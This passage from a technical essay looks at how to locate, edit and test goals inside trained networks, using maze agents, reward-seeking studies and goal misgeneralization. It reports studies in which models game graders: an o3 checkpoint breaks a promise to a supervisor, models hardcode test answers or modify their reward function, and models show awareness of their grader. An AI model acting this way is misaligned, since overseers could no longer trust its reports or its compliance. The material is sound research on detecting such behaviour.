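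They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector greatly reduced the probability of moves towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it also worked in a different maze, provided that the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it made no difference. Subtracting the cheese vector probably hides the cheese from the network, since in many mazes it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. If each vector instead controlled how strongly the network pursues something, it would be surprising for them to work in only one direction.

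A similar reading fits the edits to channel 55. They change the location the network represents for the cheese, and the mouse goes there, as it would if someone had moved the cheese. The edits therefore change information the network uses to choose its moves, but not its tendency to go to cheese. To change that tendency, an edit would have to make the mouse go to, say, a red gem wherever the gem was, without the investigator supplying its position.

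Of the five conditions, the channel-55 edit does well on location and meets the fourth in one respect, because it can send the mouse to places where there was never any cheese in training. The mouse follows different routes to different squares, but Mini and colleagues measured only paths from the usual start. The mouse remains only partly competent, since the edits steer it less reliably than real cheese does. The random-channel control supports the choice of channels, but it swapped activations rather than setting one of them to 5.5.

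The mazes are also a weak test of search because they contain no loops. There is only one direct route between any two squares, so the network never has to compare routes, and the dead-end filling that Garriga-Alonso described would be as easy to retarget as search.

### A network with several targets

A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, applied the approach to a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. The researchers placed the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze and removed all the locks, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time and could still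 navigate the maze.

This edit easily passes on competence, but it is not localized within the layer. The thesis explains the edit's effect by how activations change during a game. They start out strongly negative in regions the agent has yet to visit and rise each time it collects something. Adding a constant imitates a later stage of the game, when the green key is next. On this account, the edit gives the agent a false record of its progress through an order it has already learned, without changing that order. The explanation is incomplete, because the researchers are unsure why subtracting 5.8 made the agent choose the red key 52% of the time. They also found it hard to predict which constants would lead to which target.

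Another experiment set the activations for chosen regions of the maze to zero. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent then always went to the remaining region. When the objects were moved around, it avoided the zeroed regions whatever they contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this result is more trustworthy than those from adding constants, which mostly pushed the network into states it would not normally enter. However, the edit only controls which places count as worth visiting.

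### Goals in the weights of a Craftax agent

Bush, who led the probing study of Sokoban, considered retargeting infeasible in that game. He turned to Craftax, which rewards an agent for many different achievements. Many of these require others first. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. He reasoned that such a game might encourage an agent to learn a general planning ability that it could aim at different goals. For *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, he trained a transformer agent with about 5 million weights for a billion steps.

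He first looked for goals in the activations. His probes for the agent's next achievement, next item and next square to interact with did no better than the baseline, because what the agent should do next is often clear from the raw observation. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

He then turned to the weights, training copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a new reward and with a strong penalty for changing the weights. The twelve new rewards were for hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or lava. He copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to earn as much reward over 1,000 episodes as the fully retrained copy.

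The weights that changed most for hunting zombies overlapped a good deal with those for hunting skeletons, which makes sense because the two tasks need similar skills. Bush also repeated the retraining for each reward with five random seeds. Many of the same weights changed most every time, whereas five random selections would have almost none in common. He takes this as evidence that these weights belong to the task. But some weights probably change a lot in any retraining, which may explain part of the overlap, so the overlap between unrelated rewards is a fairer baseline than chance. When he grafted the weights for two goals together, averaging any they shared, the agent mostly pursued both.

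Bush thinks the agent more likely has a set of immediate associations, such as a tendency to gather coal when coal is near, and that retraining strengthens one of them. He calls these associations goal-specific reflexes and finds no sign of long-term reasoning that someone could redirect. The explanation he considers less likely is that the grafted weights might evaluate how attractive each action is with respect to a goal, and the graft might strengthen that evaluation.

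The five conditions support his caution. The grafted agent succeeds over many episodes and matches the retrained one, so the graft changes what it achieves, not just single actions. But Bush had to train a network on each new goal before he knew which weights to copy, so there is no single place to write a goal into. The goals also weren't really new. Ten of the twelve rewards are for things that ordinary Craftax training already rewards the first time the agent does them, and placing stone on water or lava helps the agent get around. An agent with a separate reflex for each behavior would respond to grafting in the same way. Bush suggests that this may matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal we would want to give them. Arghal and colleagues' patching experiments on a language model in a grid world do not yet support this, since replacing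 one layer's activations at a time never changed the agent's move.

### How much can change before the circuit is a new one

Retraining can make a network pursue almost anything, so a claim of retargeting needs some limit on how much the edit changes. The number of altered weights or activations is a poor measure of this. A network's target might be spread over thousands of activations, and an edit that really changed the target would have to rewrite them all. But a few hundred new weights could be enough to add a fixed response to some input that the network did not have before.

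It seems better to ask how much information the edit must contain. In an edit to channel 55, the investigator picks one of 256 positions and always writes the same value, so the edits for two different targets differ by at most 8 bits, about what it takes to name a square. The network must supply everything about how to get there. Picking one of Bush's twelve rewards takes less than 4 bits. A graft of 500 weights could hold at least 500 bits even if each weight could only move up or down by a fixed amount, so it has room for instructions as well as the name of a goal, though this doesn't show that it contains them. Naming a target such as "what the user intends" would take more bits than naming a square unless the network already has a concept for it, which is why Wentworth's first assumption matters here.

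Another check is whether the same components do the same jobs before and after the edit. If removing some part of the network ruins its pursuit of the old target, removing it should also ruin its pursuit of the new one. Work on Minecraft agents suggests that such comparisons are possible. *MultiSTEVE-1s* found that several attention heads kept their roles when further training turned a general agent into one that follows instructions, although how strongly the heads attended to the same important frame varied a lot between agents. One would hope to see this change in strength, with the roles intact, if retraining had redirected existing components.

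It would also help to have two networks that differ in little except their goals. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, a 2024 blog post, describes producing them by training one network on two alternating reward schemes, with only 15 rounds of experience between switches, and saving a copy at each switch. The network learned to do well on each scheme by the end of its turn, with similar results across ten random seeds. Because it returns to each goal so quickly, the differences between consecutive copies should contain the goal with less of the skill mixed in.

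The edit should also remove the old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to reach one kind of coloured shape in a maze and then another. After the second round of training, the agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. Retraining therefore added a preference without fully replacing the earlier one. Bush's measurements do not rule this out, because they record how much the agent earns on the new reward, and the agent that received two grafts mostly pursued both goals. In the maze network, the mouse was still drawn to the top-right corner after every edit to the cheese channels, and in most of Mini and colleagues' examples with cheese activations taken from the bottom right, it went towards the top right instead. A stricter experiment would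 put the old and new targets in the same maze and count how often the edited network goes to each.

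## Telling a reward or value estimate from a pursued objective

To edit a network's goal, an investigator first has to find the part that holds it. One candidate is an internal signal that rises when things are going well, which networks trained on reward often have. The network may use this signal to choose its actions, or the signal may only predict how well the network is about to do.

### Reward, value and the critic

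Reward is the number *r* that the training process gives for an action. The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there onwards, given how it behaves. The Q-function gives the same total for a state and a particular first action. The Bellman equation connects the two. For an agent with policy *π*,

*Q*π(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E[*V*π(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and *V*π(*s*) is the average of *Q*π(*s*, *a*) over the actions that the policy takes in *s*.

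Suppose a mouse starts at a fork. The left path ends immediately at a crumb, with a reward of 0.5. The right path leads into a passage whose only exit is a piece of cheese, with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, going right has a Q of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going left has a Q of 0.5. If the mouse always goes right, the fork has a value of 0.9. If it takes each path half the time, the value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. A value is therefore partly a prediction of the agent's own behaviour.

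Actor-critic training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, trains two components together. The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. Let the actor be a single number *θ*, so that the mouse goes right with probability σ(*θ*), which is 50% when *θ* = 0. After each move, training computes the temporal-difference (TD) error,

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

which measures how much better the move turned out than the critic expected. Training then adds half of *δ* to *V*(*s*) and, after a right turn at the fork, adds *δ*(1 − σ(*θ*)) to *θ*.

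Suppose all these numbers start at 0 and the mouse happens to go right twice. On the first trip, turning right gives *δ* = 0, and reaching the cheese gives *δ* = 1, which raises the value of the passage to 0.5. On the second trip, turning right gives *δ* = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so *θ* rises to 0.225 and the chance of going right to 56%. The critic's value estimate lets the mouse learn at the fork from a reward that comes later.

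After many trips, *θ* might reach 5, and the mouse would go right 99.3% of the time. If someone then deleted the critic, or set its estimate for the passage to −100, the mouse would still go right just as often, because σ(5) doesn't depend on any value estimate. The critic predicts reward accurately and influenced every step of training, but the trained mouse doesn't use it to choose a direction.

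In larger networks, the actor and critic often share most of their layers, so a probe on the actor's activations could easily find value information that the actor does not use. Similarly, on the chess network's forgotten puzzles, the value output usually favoured a move that the network did not play.

Other agents do choose by value. A mouse could store 0.9 for the right path and 0.5 for the left, and take the path with the larger number. Changing the 0.9 to 0 would send this mouse left. Its value estimate could be as accurate as the critic's, so an investigator cannot use accuracy to distinguish the two kinds of mouse.

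### Value-like signals in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in models that solve mathematics problems. They treated the text so far as the state, whose value is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. They trained a two-layer probe to predict this value from a layer's activations, then removed the probe's least important inputs. Fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons were enough to predict the value, and the researchers called these value neurons.

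Before the model starts its answer, the neurons predict only moderately well whether it will succeed. Xu and colleagues measure the chance that the probe rates a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, where guessing would score 50%. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average was 67%. Question length alone scored 62%, and for one model it predicted success better than the neurons did on both benchmarks. By the end of the answer, the neurons mostly scored above 80%.

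In a model with seven billion weights, Xu and colleagues set the value neurons in one layer, 1% of that layer's neurons, to zero. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while removing random neurons lowered it by at most 1.8 points. Removing the value neurons from one layer also lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 points, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

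This ablation made the model worse at solving problems. It did not make the model pursue something else, which is what we would look for if the neurons held its objective. Xu and colleagues also found neurons that follow TD errors from one paragraph to the next. For example, if fresh attempts succeed 50% of the time before a paragraph and 90% after it, the error is 0.4, ignoring discounting. The researchers' program, rather than the model, used this signal to choose among four candidates for each next step. This raised average accuracy over three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The improvement suggests that the models contain a useful estimate that they do not fully use when writing.

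Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) reported a similar finding in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a game in which it goes left or right twice and then receives a reward. The prompt asked it to maximise reward, and it learned by trial and error over 30 rounds, with its weights fixed. One sparse autoencoder feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of a standard learning algorithm fitted to the model's choices. Switching off this feature made the model earn less and behave less like the algorithm, so the feature affected the model's choices.

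In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of separate agents that were learning to cross a 5 by 5 grid. Switching off four TD-like features made these predictions worse, but Llama made no choices of its own. In a third task, which had no reward, Llama read the places visited on a random walk and predicted the next one. Demircan and colleagues again found TD-like features, which tracked errors in predicting future places, so a TD-like signal need not be about reward. In the first task, the reward came from the prompt, as did the aim of rhyming in Claude's couplets.

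Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, studied the training reward more directly. They used probes on sparse features to estimate the feedback implicit in the activations of models trained on human feedback, then compared the estimates with the true feedback. A close match would show that a model has learned what its raters like, but not that it chooses its words in order to be liked.

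### Whether training produces reward-seekers

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained network. His argument concerned policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. These methods reinforce an action in proportion to its return, *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, so reward determines how strongly training reinforces the computations that led to the action. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training reinforces whatever made it notice and pick up rubbish, but not a desire for reward unless thoughts about reward were already contributing to its choices.

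Turner also considered a robot that later discovers the button that delivers its reward. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. He answered the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but few if any animals aim to do so.

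The scope of this argument is disputed. The LessWrong forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans at run time by comparing imagined futures by their predicted reward. Without its reward predictor, this agent could not make the comparison, whereas the mouse's critic could be deleted without affecting its choices.

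Language models complicate Turner's argument because their pretraining text discusses reward, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

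*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that we should expect something close to reward-seeking. A single goal that applies in every context may be reinforced more often than many separate habits, and seeking reward requires no further reasoning about long-term plans. An earlier Redwood post proposes judging any motive by how far a system with that motive would cause its own selection. Several motives do well by this standard, including seeking reward for the whole episode, the return on the current action, or deployment. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, the return on every action equals the reward for the episode, so the first two motives lead to identical behaviour. Certifying only that a system "seeks reward" is therefore too vague.

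Turner's evidence includes an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often cheat in other ways, such as by hardcoding the answers to tests, but Turner distinguishes this from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He also warns that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI.

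*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence on the other side, from activations, in Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against a representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered training reward, so the model does use that representation. But a model whose only objective was to complete the task might also use it, as a clue to what the task requires.

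### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a test for a similar problem in animals. A rat that runs to the water in a maze may be after water, or it may have learned to turn left. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that, unlike habits, combine with new knowledge to guide behaviour. They credit Dickinson (1985) with the test, called outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes a previously rewarding outcome worthless, or moves the water, and watches whether the rat still goes to the old place. In another common version, a rat learns to press a lever for food and later falls ill after eating that food elsewhere. The experimenter then offers the lever again but delivers no food, so the rat cannot learn from pressing it that the reward has lost its value. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows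 about the lever with its new dislike of the food.

For a trained network, "worthless" could mean that the cheese no longer earns reward or that the path no longer leads to the cheese. The table shows what four kinds of mouse would do at the fork if they learned one of these facts somewhere else, before taking another trip.

| How the mouse chooses | Cheese no longer earns reward | Passage no longer leads to cheese |
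|---|---|---|
| Stored response: "go right" | Right | Right |
| Stored values: 0.9 for right, 0.5 for left | Right | Right |
| Plans, and wants cheese | Right | Left |
| Plans, and wants reward | Left | Left |

Neither change distinguishes the first two mice, but editing the stored 0.9 would. The table also shows that still going right once the cheese stops earning reward doesn't show that a mouse acts from habit, since a mouse that wants the cheese itself has no reason to stop going right.

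Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI have tested something close to the first of these changes on language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only preferences, never how a model behaves, so that a copy has no described behaviour to imitate.

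The grader's and the leadership's preferences must be opposed, because in early experiments that changed only one party's preferences, models inferred that the others agreed. One model trained to please the leadership adopted a coding style that it believed EU law favored, because it reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law.

Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from the training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The researchers usually report such gaps in log odds, which gives about 4.2 for the late checkpoint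 and 0.7 for the early one.

They also used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew, while shifts between pairs of other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply follow any new belief more readily. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

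To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method identified the right party for the first two across four tests, but on three of those tests the model trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader. They suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leanings.

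This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's choices depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, at least in these tasks and this one training run. It falls short of a devaluation test because those beliefs came from further training, which may have changed other things. The definition also covers both a model that pursues approval as an end and one that pursues it as a means to something else. The experiment compares behaviour, so it doesn't show where in the network the preference is.

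### A devaluation test on a network's internals

An investigator who has found a candidate signal, such as one that seems to encode how highly a network rates an outcome X, could run a stricter version of the test.

1. Choose a network that reliably reaches two outcomes, X and Y, and prefers X when both are available.
2. Freeze the weights and lower the rating of X alone, by editing the activations that represent it. Leave the representations of routes and positions unchanged.
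3. Place the network several moves from both outcomes, in mazes it has not seen. Record its first choice, before it receives any reward or reaches X again.
4. Repeat this with edits of the same size to Y and to an irrelevant object, then restore the rating of X and check that the network goes back to it.

Suppose the investigator changes the rating of the cheese from 1 to 0. If the mouse plans, its score for going right should drop from 0.9 to 0 during the same decision, and it should go left. If the mouse uses stored values, the score would stay at 0.9 until experience changed it. Suppose this second mouse keeps learning from the worthless cheese, moving each estimate halfway to its new target on each trip. Its value for going right would still be 0.9 after one trip, then 0.675 after two and 0.45 after three, at which point it would first prefer the crumb. An investigator who saw only its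 fourth trip would mistake it for a mouse that plans.

Freezing the weights does not prevent this kind of learning, since Llama learned its game from the prompt, so the first choice has to count most. Long training also complicates the test, because animals that have practised a task long enough tend to persist out of habit, and networks usually train far longer than rats. A network might also learn to treat signs of devaluation like any other cue, with a rule such as "if X looks bad, go to Y", so the test should devalue an outcome that was never devalued in training.

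### When a located signal counts as an objective

Before calling a signal an objective, an investigator has to show that the network uses it to make choices. Cutting the connection between the signal and the choice, while leaving the signal intact, should make the choice stop depending on it. The mouse's critic fails this test. The value-like numbers in the Sokoban network's path channels pass, because the network compares them when it picks a direction, although they rate pushes rather than final outcomes.

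Editing the signal also has to change which outcome the network chooses, while leaving it able to reach either one. When Xu and colleagues removed value neurons, accuracy collapsed, which does not meet this requirement. The size of the number also has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho argue that reward numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent. So the investigator should predict where the choice will switch. If the mouse rates the cheese at 0.6, going right still scores 0.54 and beats the crumb, but at 0.5 it scores 0.45 and loses. The mouse should therefore switch near 0.56 if the signal is an objective, but there is no reason to expect a switch there if the signal merely pushes the mouse left.

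The remaining alternative is that the signal forecasts reward. A forecast of reward depends on how well the agent will act, so the investigator can interfere with the agent's movements and see whether the signal falls. If the mouse has to pick its path by tossing a coin, a value estimate for the fork should drop from 0.9 to 0.7 once it reflects the coin toss, but the rating of the cheese should stay at 1. Knowledge about rewards needs a similar check. A model may know exactly what reward models favour, as one that Anthropic researchers trained for an audit did, but we could conclude that it acts on this knowledge only if its choices changed when the knowledge did.

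## Showing that the objective departs from the training reward in new situations

If cheese is always in the same corner during training, the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching that corner call for the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Only a situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour can show which one a network learned.

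The network also has to stay competent in the new situation. If a maze is so strange that the mouse only bumps into walls, that behavior is equally likely under both objectives, so it is no more informative than the walk to the corner in training.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks. They define this as an agent earning little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They used video games with program-generated levels, so that agents had to learn general skills instead of memorising levels.

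In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

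An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why this control matters. Its trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If a coin-seeking agent would succeed 95% of the time and a coin-blind one 55.5%, one collected coin favours coin-seeking by less than two to one, while one missed coin favours coin-blindness by about nine to one.

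Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of them made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and a larger share helped further. The maze network, which heads for the top right corner after training with the cheese always there, was harder to change. They let the cheese vary within a region around the corner, from size 1 to size 16. The network did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason for the difference is that a random coin can be far from the end of the level, whereas cheese in a small region is always near the corner.

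Two other experiments separated the reward from different kinds of proxies. In one, a simulated mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the other, an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

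Langosco and colleagues state that this work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because a network can misgeneralize in this way without running any search.

### Checking that the network is still competent

They also propose a formal test of competence, which compares two descriptions of a path through an environment. An "agent" heads for some goal, and a "device" chooses each move by a fixed rule based on what is in front of it. The path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under a mixture of many possible agents than under a mixture of many possible devices. They tried this on program-generated paths in a 20 by 20 grid. When the goal moved and the path still led to its old position, the negative log-probability averaged 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. That gap of 15.9 means the path was about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture.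 For a policy that knew one fixed route and otherwise moved at random, the averages were 72 under the agent mixture and 69 under the device mixture, and the test put the probability that the path came from an agent at only 7%.

The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and it needs a sensible list of possible goals, which is hard to write down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition of goal misgeneralization is also incomplete, because it requires low reward without specifying how low.

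Simpler controls are more practical. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the line-and-gem experiment in 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends. In mazes this small, an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so which object an agent reached is, by itself, little evidence of a preference. The paper therefore plots each agent's preference against its capability, and marks agents that take 100 steps or more as worse than random.

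*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and collected negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first result suggests that the agent had learned to follow its partner instead of working out the order.

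They count a model as capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. This definition suits language models, which often have abilities that they do not show by default.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues also found a simple case in Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They gave it example dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an arithmetic expression. When a new expression had no unknown variables, the model could still ask a redundant question, such as "What's 6?" It might have learned the goal of asking before answering, or it might equally have been copying the form of the examples.

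Other attempts failed. A follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes a test of whether a model that summarised news articles had learned that real-world facts are important. If it had, it might invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but it seemed to the researchers to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

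Researchers have recently produced such failures deliberately. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters in equal proportion. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B. Bob does the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on only the questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

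The questions were identical, so lost ability does not explain the fall. The model had become Alice almost every time. The paper describes the model as a weighted mixture of policies, and reinforcement learning as a process that raises the weights of those that earn the most in training. It also proves that, in an idealised version of this process, if two policies both earn the maximum, the one that starts out more probable becomes ever more probable relative to the other. So where two objectives are equivalent in training, the one the model ends up with may depend on what the model was like beforehand.

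This existence proof is partly artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge, because they built both policies into the model themselves. It is also closer to switching between two stored responses than to pursuing an objective. The experiments on o3's beliefs about its grader come closer to separating two objectives, because the model had to choose between satisfying the grader and satisfying the leadership.

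### Four other explanations

If an agent passes a coin and continues to the end of the level, an investigator has to rule out four other explanations before concluding that the agent pursues the end of the level.

The agent may have lost the relevant capability. If it cannot jump onto a platform in the middle of a level, it will miss coins there whatever objective it pursues. Experimenters can control for this by placing the coin only where the agent can demonstrably go. One way to check is to train a copy briefly on coins in those places and see whether it gets them quickly.

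An agent that departs from the training reward in a new situation may have misperceived something. If it has only seen coins beside a wall, it might not register a coin anywhere else. Or it might register the coin but be wrong about the consequences, as the medical system was about patients on a second drug. A probe that finds the coin's position in the activations during the test would show that information about the coin had at least reached the network's internal state. Behaviour alone can't show this. When Langosco and colleagues compared 950 images with and without a coin, the critic's value estimate hardly changed, but that could reflect either indifference to the coin or failure to detect it.

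Behaviour that departs from the training reward may come from a habit rather than an objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes shortcut reward functions, where a network learns the wrong goal, from shortcut policies, where it learns a response that happened to work. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. This rules out the wall as a goal, but "keep moving right" sounds more like a habit than an outcome the agent pursues. A better control would be a level whose right end the agent can reach only by first going left. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck, while one that pursues the right end would turn round.

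The agent may also have several weak goals. Brown and Young, whose retrained agents still valued their first goal, tested 298 maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They gave each object a score, so that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. An agent that chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time should then choose A over C 90% of the time, because the two odds of three to one multiply to nine to one. For 108 of these agents, scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the others.

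These agents therefore have fairly consistent preferences among objects they never met in training, but the preferences vary in strength. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' mouse preferred colour to shape, so a single choice between two objects is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a third. Repeating the test with many pairs, and at different distances, distinguishes one dominant objective from a mixture. Even a consistent departure from reward may come from how a network searches rather than what it searches for, as the Sokoban network's neglect of the step penalty probably does.

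### Predicting the outcome from inside the network

After a test, it is easy to find an objective that explains the result. If a mouse goes to the corner, an investigator can say it wanted the corner. Internal evidence is much more persuasive if the investigator uses it to predict where the network will go in a situation nobody has tried. CoinRun shows how such a prediction could fail. The critic gave its highest values just before the end wall, so anyone who took the critic for the objective would have wrongly predicted, in all 114 cases, that the agent would stop there.

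For a mouse that trained with yellow cheese in the top right corner, the experiment would have four steps.

1. **List the candidate objectives.** These are whatever always accompanied reward in training: cheese, yellow things, the top right corner. At least one candidate should be a habit, such as moving up or right whenever possible. Labelled features from a sparse autoencoder may suggest others that a person would not think of.

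2. **Build environments that separate them.** Every candidate outcome must be within reach, and the mouse must have shown that it can handle mazes of this size and layout. In the first maze below, the mouse starts at the bottom left, with white cheese at the bottom right and a yellow gem at the top left. In the second, it starts in a pocket that opens only downwards, and yellow cheese lies at the bottom left.

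| Candidate | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Bottom right | Bottom left |
| Anything yellow | Top left | Bottom left |
| Top right corner | Top right | Top right |
| Habit of moving up or right | Up and right until something blocks it | Stays in the pocket |

3. **Register a prediction.** With the weights frozen, the investigator locates the representation that drives the mouse's choices and writes down where it will go in each maze, before anyone runs the test.

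4. **Make an edit that flips the result.** The investigator changes only the located representation and predicts a new destination in the same mazes. The same controls apply as for any retargeting edit.

The third step is difficult because the cheese is always in the corner of the training mazes, so a signal that tracks the cheese and one that tracks the corner peak on the same square. Recording activations in those mazes cannot distinguish the two signals. The investigator has to trace the signal back through the weights to see whether the network computes it from yellow pixels or from the edges of the picture. A weaker alternative is to show the network new pictures and record its activations without letting it move.

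Many correct predictions about the same agent can also be weak evidence. A mouse that pursues the corner goes there in every maze, so ten correct predictions about one mouse may amount to one lucky guess among four candidates. An investigator who identified the objectives of ten separately trained mice, without knowing how each was trained, would have about one chance in a million of doing so by guessing. Even then, beating guesswork is not enough, because Brown and Young can predict agents' preferences from their training history alone. Their method describes each agent, which has 4.8 million weights, with ten numbers. When they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A prediction from internals should do better than a prediction from training history, or succeed where nobody knows the history.

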